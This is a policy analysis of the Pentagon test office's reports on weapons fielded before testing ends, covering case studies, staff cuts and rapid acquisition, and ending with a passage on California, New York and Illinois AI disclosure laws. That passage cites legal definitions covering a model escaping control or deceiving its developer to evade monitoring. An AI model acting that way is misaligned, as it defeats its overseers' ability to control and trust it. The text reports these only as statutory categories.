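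Later tests should show whether a program repaired a fault. But a repair that follows an early fielding report is weak evidence that the report caused it, because programs repair many faults without one. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2012 listed 23 systems with significant problems discovered in testing. A year later, DOT&E counted 15 that had made fixes and had verified them in operational tests or were running or planning such tests. Few of the 23 can have had an early fielding report, since the office wrote only two or three a year at the time.

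A warning to users is the hardest effect for outsiders to see. It might lead to a message to a unit, an extra day of training or a change in tactics, but the military rarely makes any of these public.

Cuts to later purchases are easy to find in budget papers, but it is harder to tell what caused them. A service may buy less because a weapon did poorly in testing, because money ran short or because the threat changed.

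The best evidence would be a law, committee report or hearing in which members of Congress cited an early fielding report as their reason for acting. Searching for such citations would still miss some cases, because staff who relied on a classified report might not be free to say so.

### The cases side by side

The date of the decision to deploy is rarely public, so the table often gives the date of first use instead. Where a report's text is not public, the warning comes from DOT&E's annual entries of about the same time.

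| System | Decision or first use | Early fielding report | Main warning | Advice carried out? | Outcome | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land Warrior | Left for Iraq in April 2007 | April 2007 | Communications security lacked certification; soldiers needed a quick release for the battery | Unknown | Army ordered sets for another brigade in September 2007 | Army had withdrawn future funding before the report |
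| Manpack radio | Army issued it in July–August 2013 | December 2013 | Short range, frequent failures | Yes, according to DOT&E; what the troops heard is unknown | Still not suitable in 2014; Army opened later purchases to all manufacturers | Army was already preparing a competition |
| JLENS radar balloons | Senior officers approved the exercise in January 2013; first balloon went up in December 2014 | February 2014, not sent to Congress | Poor reliability | Unknown | Balloon broke loose in October 2015; Congress cut funding; program ended | The accident; Army leaders' earlier wish to cancel |
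| Torpedo defense for carriers | First carrier left in February 2014 | April 2014 and March 2015 | No effective capability shown against realistic attacks | 14 recommendations still open in late 2015 | Five carriers sailed with it; Navy suspended work in September 2018 | Cost |
| Littoral Combat Ship, Freedom design | In Singapore during 2013 | December 2013 | Gun problems, unreliable equipment, too little testing | In part | More ships deployed; planned purchase fell from 52 to 40 | Similar criticism in annual reports; demand for a stronger ship |
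| Littoral Combat Ship, mine-clearing equipment on the Independence design | Not found | June 2016 | No effective capability shown | Unknown | Navy canceled the main minehunting system | Failed Navy trial in 2015 |
| SURTASS towed sonar | Not found | February 2014 | Classified | Unknown | Operational testing resumed in September 2014 | Test had begun before the report |
| AN/SQQ-89 sonar upgrade | Before the operational test began in May 2014 | December 2014 | Evidence of success only in deep water | Unknown | Test still unfinished two years later | None known |
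| Massive Ordnance Penetrator | Not found | October 2013, the third on this bomb | Not public | Unknown | First combat use in June 2025 | Almost 12 years in which to modify it |

The table leaves out the Mk 48 torpedo upgrade of May 2019 because no early fielding report on it has turned up. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Says Navy Fielded New Torpedo Mods Before Testing Ended* covers the upgrade.

None of the nine rows lists a canceled deployment. The closest case to a narrowed deployment is the carrier Theodore Roosevelt, which sailed without active sonar after DOT&E advised the Navy to fix and retest the sonar. But the Navy may have had no choice, because the sonar was not ready.

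The torpedo defense reports are the most likely to have affected later spending, though any effect was slow. In February 2015, ten months after the first report, the U.S. Navy's *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense* (2015), a budget paper, called the fielding so far "successful" and asked for more money, partly to speed up a defense against several torpedoes fired together. DOT&E's much harsher second report came a month later. The Navy cut future funding in the summer of 2016.

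James Geurts, the Navy's top acquisition official, eventually told reporters that the equipment was coming off the ships because the Navy had weighed its effectiveness against its cost and decided to stop deploying it, according to Defense Daily, which put the program at over $700 million. This makes DOT&E's findings more relevant than if the Navy had simply run out of money. But the Navy's own testers had conducted the same trials, and Geurts did not credit the test office in the remarks Defense Daily quoted.

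The early fielding report on the Littoral Combat Ship may also have influenced what was fielded, but its effect cannot be separated from that of DOT&E's annual report, which made much of the same criticism in January 2014. On February 24, 2014, about two months after the early fielding report, the Secretary of Defense barred new contract negotiations beyond 32 ships. DOT&E later recounted that he told the Navy to propose something more capable and lethal. His successor set the total at 40 in December 2015.

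The report on the ship's mine-clearing equipment came too late to explain the main change, the cancellation of the Navy's minehunting system. DOT&E attributes the cancellation to a technical evaluation that the system had failed in 2015. An independent review team had also recommended buying no more of the system's underwater vehicles.

According to DOT&E's *Surveillance Towed Array Sensor System (SURTASS) and Compact Low Frequency Active (CLFA)*, the office issued its report on the SURTASS sonar because the operational test, which began in fiscal 2012, faced "significant and uncertain delays". The office seems to have wanted to give users information before the full evaluation was ready, so the report could be useful even if it didn't change anything the Navy did.

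### What Gilmore thought the reports were for

In his introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016), Gilmore described early fielding reports as part of his effort to get new equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan quickly, using whatever data existed, and not as a way to stop deployments. He wrote that the problems the reports identified were "either fixed before deployment or made known to the combatant commanders".

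This standard is easy to meet, because sending a report to a commander is enough to make a problem known. Gilmore did not say how many problems fell into each group or what commanders did with the information. The faulty interceptors on the first carrier would count as a success by this standard, since the Navy and the readers of DOT&E's update knew about the fault while the ship was still at sea.

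His most persuasive example is the MRAP armored truck, although DOT&E called its reports on that vehicle "special reports". The program office had planned to test the trucks only against the explosion sizes in its minimum requirements. Insurgents were using larger bombs, so DOT&E insisted on tests against those. The tests exposed serious weaknesses and large differences between models.

Gilmore wrote that his office immediately reported its findings to Pentagon leaders and commanders in the field, despite resistance from the Army. The program office then developed changes for both new trucks and those already in the war zone. Troops changed their tactics, and the Army and Marine Corps considered the differences between models when they chose which trucks to keep. Gilmore thought the reports had "likely saved lives".

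This account comes from Gilmore's farewell review of his own accomplishments, and the Army might tell it differently. It is specific, though, and includes repairs, warnings and effects on the later fleet. The MRAP was an unusually good case for this kind of influence because the danger was obvious and engineers could add protection to an existing truck. They could do much less about a radio frequency that does not carry far, or a ship whose basic design makes it vulnerable.

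In another introduction published by DOT&E, Gilmore wrote that developers can fix problems quickly "provided the information gained from operational testing is used". The duty to report on early fielding does nothing to ensure that the information is used.

### What happens when the services disagree

The broadest outside evidence is GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a review of disputes between the test office (DOT&E) and weapon programs. The services told GAO that 42 of the 454 programs DOT&E oversaw from fiscal 2010 through 2014 had had significant disputes with the office. GAO studied ten of the most serious and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten and that most of the disputes had ended, or probably would end, in its favor.

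This seems to conflict with the table because most of the disputes were about how to test a weapon, where the Director has legal power to approve test plans. Over the five years, the office approved 375 operational test plans and 245 broader master plans, and disapproved only 14 documents of either kind. Those figures leave out plans that a service changed to avoid a refusal, so they probably understate the office's power.

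The Director used that power with the P-8A, a Navy aircraft for hunting submarines. In 2013 the Navy wanted to begin full-rate production, but it had postponed testing of the aircraft's ability to search wide areas. DOT&E told the Navy that it would not send the pre-production report until they agreed on how to test the next version, which was supposed to add that ability. The Navy accepted a more demanding test plan, and production went ahead on schedule. The Director cannot bargain like this with an early fielding report, because the service can already deploy the weapon.

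The P-8A also led to one of the clearest disagreements about what the office reports. Navy officials objected that DOT&E had held them responsible for a capability they had chosen to postpone. According to GAO, officials from the P-8A program and a helmet program also complained that DOT&E had obscured that their systems met their requirements. DOT&E replied that it had stated this clearly and also had to describe limitations. DOT&E had the better argument on the P-8A because, as Gilmore pointed out, the aircraft's key requirements covered reliability and the equipment it carried but did not require it to show that it could find a submarine.

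The helmet dispute is closer to early fielding because the Enhanced Combat Helmet was a response to an urgent request. DOT&E, drawing on advice from the Armed Forces Medical Examiner, reported that the shell could bend inward when hit and cause serious injury or death. The Marine Corps said the effect on health was unknown. It preferred the new helmet to the one Marines already had and went on to full-rate production.

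The Marine Corps may well have been right to field the helmet. A helmet that stops a bullet but sometimes injures the wearer can be better than one that lets the bullet through. But the case shows that a service can publicly disagree with a serious warning and field the equipment anyway. Testing did have an effect earlier in the program. The helmet failed a small-arms test in June 2012 after a manufacturing change, was redesigned, and passed in April 2013.

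The services chose the 42 programs in GAO's study, and the ten cases are not a sample of weapons fielded early. The cases are good evidence that DOT&E can win an argument about testing, but they provide little evidence of what happens after it criticizes a weapon that troops already have.

### How Congress used the office's work

I found no hearing statement, committee report or budget paper that cites an early fielding report as the reason for a decision. Congress did use DOT&E's work as a whole, most visibly on the Littoral Combat Ship.

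Gilmore (2016), in *The Navy’s Littoral Combat Ship Program*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the littoral combat ship had not yet shown it could fight effectively in any of the missions the Navy originally planned for it. The first of these ships had entered service in 2008. He testified that both designs had a near-zero chance of completing a 30-day mission without a critical failure. One ship had been fully ready for surface warfare during only 24 percent of its 2015 test period. He said he had raised the critical problems in multiple reports and memoranda over seven years, a period that included three early fielding reports on the ship.

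That testimony is fairly strong evidence that the reports had not led to fixes for the ship's main faults. The Navy had deployed three of the ships in the previous three years, and poor reliability had affected all three deployments. The Navy did not plan to test the air defense system on existing ships of the Freedom design, because it meant to replace the system between 2020 and 2025. Gilmore warned that crews would probably discover any problems with it when they came under attack.

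By then, though, the Navy had given up much of its original idea for the ship. In September 2016 it announced that each ship would specialize in one kind of warfare instead of switching between them. It also planned to merge the crews who ran the ship with those who ran the mission equipment. Gilmore thought testing and experiments had exposed the limits of the original concept. The early fielding reports were part of that evidence and may have influenced the Navy, even if nobody could identify a single report that changed its mind.

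Congress got a quicker response when it attached conditions to the ship's funding in the defense act for fiscal 2016. Within months, the Navy partly updated its test plan, and DOT&E approved the changes in March 2016. The updated plan called for more tests but did not keep any ship in port.

Congress did not always support the office. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes how the armed services committees, while working on acquisition reform, looked at officials who might slow programs down, starting with the test office. GAO's review of disputes also came from a congressional request to examine the office's impact on programs. An early fielding report was therefore likely to reach some members who worried more about delay than about untested weapons.

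### Late, powerless or secret?

The most obvious explanation for the reports' weak influence is that they come too late. In four of the six cases with usable dates, troops had the equipment before the report came out, and Land Warrior's report appeared in the month the battalion left. DOT&E now emphasizes timing more. Its March 2026 annual report describes assessments "time-phased to inform those decisions that we desire to affect".

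Yet lateness cannot fully explain this, because the warnings often existed earlier in another form. The Manpack had failed an operational test more than a year before the Army issued it. DOT&E had described the gaps in testing of the torpedo defense in its annual report of January 2014, the month before the first carrier left.

JLENS is an even better test of this explanation, since the office finished its report ten months before the first balloon went up. The exercise still went ahead, perhaps because senior officers had approved it a year before the report and nobody had to reconsider.

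The lack of a veto probably matters more. The Navy negotiated when the next step required the Director's approval or report, as with the P-8A, but it could field a system early without acting on the Director's advice. Not every ignored warning is a failure, though, because commanders have to weigh things that testers do not. In the dispute over the new aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, DOT&E wanted to set off explosives near the ship before its first deployment to see whether its equipment could withstand the shock. GAO reported that this could delay the deployment by one to six months, when the Navy was already one carrier short of the 11 that Congress required.

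Secrecy is a less convincing explanation, because the people who could act on the warnings, senior officers and the defense committees, could read the classified reports. The Littoral Combat Ship also kept deploying despite years of bad publicity. Secrecy does keep journalists and voters from applying pressure. It may also hide some successes, since the public would probably never hear about a commander who changed a plan because of a classified warning.

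This is why the best defense of the reports is hard to test. Supporters can argue that the reports are meant to inform users and later buyers, not to stop deployments. The law fits that view, since it requires a report only after the decision to deploy. Testing this defense would require interviews with the units that received the reports, or the messages they sent afterward. Without that evidence, it is reasonable to think that some warnings helped, but there is no good basis for saying how many.

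The military's biometric database offers a hint that users can want this information. After several failed attempts to deploy an upgrade, two military commands asked DOT&E to oversee an operational test. Program officials told GAO that the office had helped them get the upgrade tested and deployed on the schedule they needed. However, the commands asked for help before accepting the new version, whereas early fielding reports cover equipment already in use.

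### Even the required report does not stop production

The F-35 fighter shows the limits of the stronger duty, the pre-production report. DOT&E finished that report in early 2024, after several years of testing, and sent the results to Pentagon leaders and the defense committees to inform the production decision, according to DOT&E. Operational units had already been flying the aircraft for a long time. The Secretary of Defense and Congress went ahead with the aircraft despite serious deficiencies that POGO says the report described.

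The test office still had a large effect on how the Pentagon tested the F-35. In early 2012 it warned that the military's test ranges could not imitate current enemy air defenses well enough. A Pentagon study reached the same conclusion, and that September the Secretary approved about $491 million for better equipment, GAO reported. The office had a strong argument for the money because the F-35 had to finish a realistic test before full-rate production.

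Gilmore also persuaded the Pentagon to cancel an operational evaluation of Block 2B, an early version of the F-35. The Air Force and Navy needed the evaluation because they had said in 2012 that they might use Block 2B in combat. In March 2014 Gilmore recommended skipping the evaluation because he expected it to confirm that the aircraft would have limited military use, and to delay work on the next version. The Pentagon's chief buyer and the head of the program agreed.

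His reasoning was sensible if nobody took the early version to war. But combat use was still allowed after the test was canceled, just as full production was still allowed after an unfavorable pre-production report. Anyone who used the early version in combat would do so without the evaluation the services had said they needed.

Giving the early fielding report the same legal force would therefore have a limited effect. A service would have to wait for the Director's report before deploying a weapon, but could then deploy it whatever the report concluded. Even so, the Army would have had to wait for the report before issuing the Manpack radios, and the first carrier could not have left for the Middle East with the torpedo defense two months before Congress received the Director's report.

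## Does the duty still work with faster acquisition and a smaller test office?

The duty to report on early fielding still covers ordinary major programs. But the military now develops many weapons through a faster route, where the duty applies only if the Director chooses to oversee the program. The Director's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programs using that route in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office has also lost about half of the civilian positions it had in May 2025.

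### A route designed for early use

Congress created the rapid acquisition pathway, officially the "middle tier of acquisition", in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. It has two branches. A rapid prototyping program should demonstrate a prototype under operational conditions within five years and leave troops with something they can keep using. A rapid fielding program uses proven technology and should begin production within six months of an approved requirement and finish fielding within five years.

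Weapons on the ordinary acquisition route normally reach units after the full-rate production decision, so fielding one earlier is an exception. The rapid pathway is designed to get weapons into use early, which makes sense given how slowly ordinary programs deliver. But if the test office had to report on every early use, it would be reporting on most of the rapid programs that succeed.

Section 4201 of the U.S. Code defines a major defense acquisition program mainly by its expected cost, but it excludes certain business computer systems and programs on the rapid pathway, however expensive. A service that moves a multibillion-dollar weapon to that pathway therefore removes it from the legal category that triggers the reporting duty.

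### How the Director can restore the duty

The exclusion exempts a rapid program from the early reporting duty only if the Director has not designated it a major program. The duty is in section 4171(b), which uses the definition of a major program from section 139, the section that sets out the Director's job. That definition covers any program that qualifies under section 4201 or that the Director designates, and the exclusion limits only the first of these alternatives. On a plain reading, a designated rapid program needs the Director's approval for its operational test plan, and the Director must report to Congress if troops start using the weapon early.

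Congress left the Director's power in place when it excluded these programs. A service could object that Congress did not intend one official to undo a deliberate exclusion, but keeping that power in place counts against the objection.

The timing of the duty is a harder problem, because paragraph (5) applies before the full-rate production decision and a rapid program may never have one. The same difficulty arose with the JLENS balloons, which were no longer headed for production. Read literally, the paragraph covers any use while no such decision has been made, including every use of a weapon that never gets one. A service lawyer could argue that a report tied to a decision nobody plans to make can never fall due. The literal reading is better, because otherwise a program could avoid the report by never asking for full-rate production.

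The office seems to accept that it can bring these programs under its authority. It approves test strategies for some of them. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, an entry in its fiscal 2025 annual report, says that one flight test needed no approved plan because it was not an operational test, which implies that an operational test of the same rapid program would need one. The office also sent Congress early fielding reports on the carriers' torpedo defense, even though neither of its two parts cost enough to count as a major program.

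The office has not made clear whether it thinks the early reporting duty follows automatically. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report gives the criteria for its oversight list, which include strong interest from Congress and importance to a critical mission, but does not explain whether being on the list counts as a designation under section 139. In a June 2026 report on the office's reorganization, GAO asked whether explicit requirements were needed to ensure that the office oversees rapid programs "in some form", which implies that the Director can currently leave them out.

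The 15 programs on the list may include the most important ones, so the number doesn't show what share of the money or risk the office oversees. But it is low given that Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024, according to Military Times, specifically to widen the office's oversight of the pathway.

### Dark Eagle

The Army's Dark Eagle is a ground-launched missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. A battery has four launchers with two missiles each and can hit targets up to 1,725 miles away, according to UA.News' *US Army declares first hypersonic battery ready*. In August 2023, the Army moved the program to the rapid fielding branch of the pathway.

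The Army's program on the pathway includes only the launchers, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The Navy designs the missile, which it also plans to fire from destroyers and submarines. This division could weaken an early fielding report, because a Director who kept strictly to the Army's program would evaluate only the ground equipment, while Congress would mainly want to know whether the missile reaches and destroys its target.

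There was little evidence on either point when DOT&E published its entry in March 2026. The first successful flight using both the command vehicle and a launcher was in December 2024. The Navy's initial sled and flight tests in fiscal 2024 did not include realistic targets, so they provided no direct evidence of the weapon's effect on them. DOT&E warned that planners might therefore fire more missiles than they need, or too few to achieve their aim. Either mistake would be serious for a battery with eight missiles.

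The Army had also not yet evaluated how the whole system would cope with physical attack, jamming and cyberattack together. It planned to test this between late 2025 and March 2027. DOT&E concluded that it did not have enough data to judge whether Dark Eagle was effective, suitable or survivable, and did not expect to have enough until operational tests finished between January and March 2027.

Three successful flights do not fill this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* describes two of them, a flight of more than 2,000 miles from a ground stand in Hawaii and a launch of the shared missile from Florida on March 26, 2026. The other was the December 2024 test. If flights are independent, a missile that fails one time in three would still have a (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, chance of three successes in a row.

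### Is the first battery in service?

The Army missed its September 2023 and September 2025 target dates for the first Dark Eagle battery. On December 17, 2025, it announced that it had activated the battery but did not disclose that the missiles were not ready, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army confirms further delay to deployment of Dark Eagle hypersonic missile*. In Bloomberg Government's *US Army Says It's On Track to Deploy First US Hypersonic Weapon* (2025), published the same day, the Army said deliveries were on schedule for fielding by the end of the year. In January 2026, it acknowledged that it had missed that date too.

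Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programs, predicted on March 18 that the battery would have everything it needed "within a few weeks" (Bloomberg Government, *Army ‘Very Close’ to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile*, 2026). In July an Army spokesman told Janes that the battery was still going through fielding, training and integration. On October 14 the Army still had not finished, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's account of a Bloomberg story (*Bloomberg*, 2026).

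Five weeks later, on November 19, Lozano told an interviewer that the first battery was complete: "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go," as quoted in Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. He did not say when or where the Army fielded it. Some caution is reasonable because his March forecast was wrong by about six months or more, but this time he was describing something that had already happened.

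A unit is "fielded" when it has its equipment and training, whether or not the weapon has passed an operational test. If Lozano is right, the battery became available for use about two to four months before DOT&E expected to have the data for a full evaluation. It is unclear whether the operational assessment, a smaller test planned for July to September 2026, took place. DOT&E wrote in one place that the assessment would finish in that period and in another that it would start then.

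It is also unclear whether Congress has received an early fielding report on Dark Eagle, because DOT&E's entry does not mention one. The office promised a classified report after the operational assessment but did not say who would receive it. The report's label could matter, because Congress is entitled to an early fielding report, but the office has kept at least one operational assessment inside the Pentagon.

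Congress knows about the main gaps from the annual report, but an early fielding report should follow the decision to put the weapon into use, not a yearly schedule. About 11 months passed between the battery's activation and Lozano's announcement, so the Director had time to write one and could have told Congress how the unit should use the missile, given what was still untested.

The Army can argue for fielding the weapon before testing is finished because China and Russia already have hypersonic weapons, and a battery may deter an enemy even if nobody has measured its reliability. But bombers and ships can already carry out long-range strikes, so the need is less urgent than it was for armored trucks in Iraq. Testing has also been useful to the program. The Army and Navy put missile production on hold until the weapon passed a test, according to Sandboxx's *Military still faces delays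 in its hypersonic weapon programs*.

### An anti-radar missile on the ordinary route

The legal question is simpler for the Navy's AARGM-ER, a longer-range version of a missile that homes in on enemy radars, because the new missile is not on the rapid pathway. The Navy has planned to declare it operational before its initial operational test.

Such a declaration means that the first unit has the missile and can use it. The declaration probably counts as a decision to "proceed to operational use", since a service has little other reason to make it. The Navy could argue that it only records that a squadron is ready, and that use begins when an aircraft carrier sails with the missiles on board. The Director's report would then be due later, and aircrews might get its warnings after they had sailed.

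The fiscal 2025 annual report has an entry on the AARGM-ER, so the missile is under the office's oversight, but it is unclear whether Congress has received an early fielding report on it. Aircrews face less risk than they would with an entirely new type of weapon, as long as they can still carry the older version and know when to prefer it.

### Half the civilian positions

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

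Although an office can accumulate work that no law requires, "non-statutory" is an awkward test for rapid programs, because the law largely lets the Director choose which ones to oversee. A Director who kept only the work that the statutes plainly require could stop overseeing most of these programs. Carroll Quade, who signed the March 2026 annual report, was performing the Director's duties without Senate confirmation to the post.

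The office later regained some of the positions. The table uses GAO's figures for authorized civilian positions, with totals added.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
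| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The recovery was uneven. By January the cyber group had nearly all its positions back, while the land warfare group had about a quarter.

The office managed with about 45 government staff in 2006, when its oversight list was much longer, which suggests that an office of this size can function. But it now also has to test software and defenses against cyberattack on a scale that was unusual in 2006, and the cuts removed two-thirds of its civilian positions almost at once.

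GAO's report is mainly concerned with the sudden loss of staff. GAO interviewed the office's action officers, who follow individual programs. They had received more programs, programs in fields where they had no expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The officers are not neutral, since they had just lost most of their colleagues, but GAO similarly concluded that the cuts limit how many programs the office can oversee and how closely.

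A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because a contractor manages the database. The office lost some of its secure workspace too, which made it harder to work with classified information. That matters for early fielding reports because many of those whose classification status is known are classified.

### A shorter oversight list

The office reduced its workload by overseeing fewer programs. Its oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. The shorter list works out to about 3.8 programs for each of the office's 45 civilian positions in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the staff cuts. With the old list, the ratio would have been about 5.9. These ratios are rough because they include administrative staff and leave out military officers and contractors.

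Some of the 92 missing entries reflect bookkeeping changes. DOT&E said it had merged some programs and removed others from operational oversight but kept them under live-fire oversight. POGO gives different figures, 152 programs compared with 251 a year earlier, perhaps because it counts only those with operational testing.

POGO names the Army's new XM7 rifle as one weapon that the office dropped from operational testing. If a program is not major by cost, the duty to report on its early use would depend on the Director's designation, so taking it off the list may also end that duty. A smaller office therefore has a reason to designate fewer programs, because it would have fewer early reports to write.

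The action officers also worried that the services could use the rapid pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO's summary does not name a program that has done so. The services do have an incentive to avoid tests, but they also have good reasons to want the pathway's speed, so choosing the pathway is not in itself evidence that a service wants to avoid them.

### The fiscal 2025 figures

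DOT&E published 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal 2025. In 10 of them, it could not make one or more of its three main judgments because it lacked data from early fielding and early operational testing, so it described the system's progress instead, as it had with Land Warrior. The office therefore still evaluates weapons that troops receive early, whatever it calls the reports. But the 28 evaluations went to the services, Congress "and/or" the Secretary, and the office does not say how many reached Congress.

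It also assessed the testing behind 26 evaluations and found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes it listed for the shortfalls included a lack of operational testing before early fielding and tests of systems that did not match what troops received. It did not report how many evaluations each cause affected, so early fielding could account for one of the ten evaluations with shortfalls or most of them. These ten may not be the same ten that lacked data for a judgment.

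The systems that the office could judge did worse than usual on two of the three main questions.

| Judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

One year covers too few systems to support firm conclusions. If each system had the earlier 53 percent chance of being effective, four or fewer of 11 would be effective about one time in five. For suitability, a result as poor as three of 13 would happen about 6 percent of the time at the earlier rate. That is more suggestive of a real decline, but the mix of systems changes every year.

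The figures also don't show that the staff cuts made testing worse. The cuts came almost eight months into the fiscal year, when the services had probably planned most of that year's tests, and DOT&E judged the share of adequate testing comparable to that of the previous nine years. The office approved 87 test plans and 28 broader strategies, but still rejected one of each because the services had not provided enough resources to check their computer models.

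Later figures may not settle the question either, because they will reflect only what the office notices and records. An overstretched action officer who misses a flaw in a test may record the testing as adequate. The share of tests rated adequate could then rise while oversight gets worse.

DOT&E hopes to adapt by using evidence from a weapon's whole life, including contractor tests and troops' use of early versions. This approach suits rapid programs, but early use produces evidence only if somebody plans to collect it, as the carriers' torpedo defense showed.

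Congress could close the gap in coverage by requiring the office to oversee rapid programs, one of the options GAO raised. Adding the roughly 95 rapid programs that were not on the oversight list in February 2026 would bring the list to about 268 programs, slightly more than in fiscal 2024, when the office had about twice as many civilian positions. A rule limited to the most expensive rapid programs would be easier to carry out. It could apply the ordinary cost threshold for major programs regardless of the acquisition pathway, so that a service could not remove a weapon from the reporting duty by switching pathways.

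## What must AI developers already disclose when they release a model?

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can also release one before they finish testing it. California requires them to publish a report on each new model, and the European Union has a similar arrangement. These rules are stricter on timing than the Pentagon's early fielding requirement, because the report is normally due by the day of release. But developers write their own reports, and none of the rules expressly requires them to list unfinished tests.

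Developers usually test whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computers. They describe the model and the results in a *system card* or *model card*. The leading companies were publishing these before any law required it.

### California's release report

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later training. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

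A smaller developer's report only has to give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, the company's website and a way to contact the company. A large developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must describe how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. A system card containing the required information meets the requirement.

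California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without disclosing how reliably the model does ordinary work. SB 53 gives a hospital no right to know how often a model misreads patient records, although the Pentagon's test office would treat the equivalent question about a weapon as central.

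The report also covers only the assessments that the developer "conducted". If a company planned ten tests and had finished six by the release date, it could summarize those six and leave out the other four, unless its framework promised all ten before release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so skipping a promised test is itself a violation. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise fewer tests.

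SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break that rule by implying in a report that unfinished testing was complete, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It is harder to challenge a developer for not mentioning an unfinished test than for falsely claiming to have finished it.

### What counts as a release

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that lets 50 businesses use a new model for their normal work must produce a report, even if it calls the program a preview, but it doesn't have to if it gives the model to 50 security firms to look for flaws. Many early-access programs combine normal use with testing, and whether they require a report depends on their primary purpose.

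It is also unclear which updates require a new report, because the developer's own framework describes how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need one. The Navy's torpedo software raised a similar problem, since an upgrade can change how a familiar product behaves without looking like a new product.

A company's use of its own model does not count as deployment, so staff can work with a powerful model for months before the public learns anything about it. SB 53 partly covers this period by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. California exempts them from its public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how informative they are.

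A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its basic report faces no fine under it.

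### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's requirements for the release report almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

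The three laws differ mostly in how closely the state follows up.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who gets the internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
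| Who sets their schedule, if not every three months | Developer | Developer, with the office's agreement | Developer, with the agency's agreement |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

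A critical safety incident includes a loss of control that injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's registration rule comes closest to a condition on release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so a developer can meet the condition without testing anything. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

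The new office's power to make rules may be the more important difference. The New York State Senate's text lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could arguably use this power to require developers to state which tests are unfinished, without another law.

It is not entirely clear when Illinois first requires the release report. The clause that requires it has no start date of its own, so the basic report is probably due from January 2027, when the act takes effect. The risk summaries depend on a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the state disclosure and whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. The uncertainty matters little for a company that already publishes the same information for California.

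### An independent auditor, but not of the model

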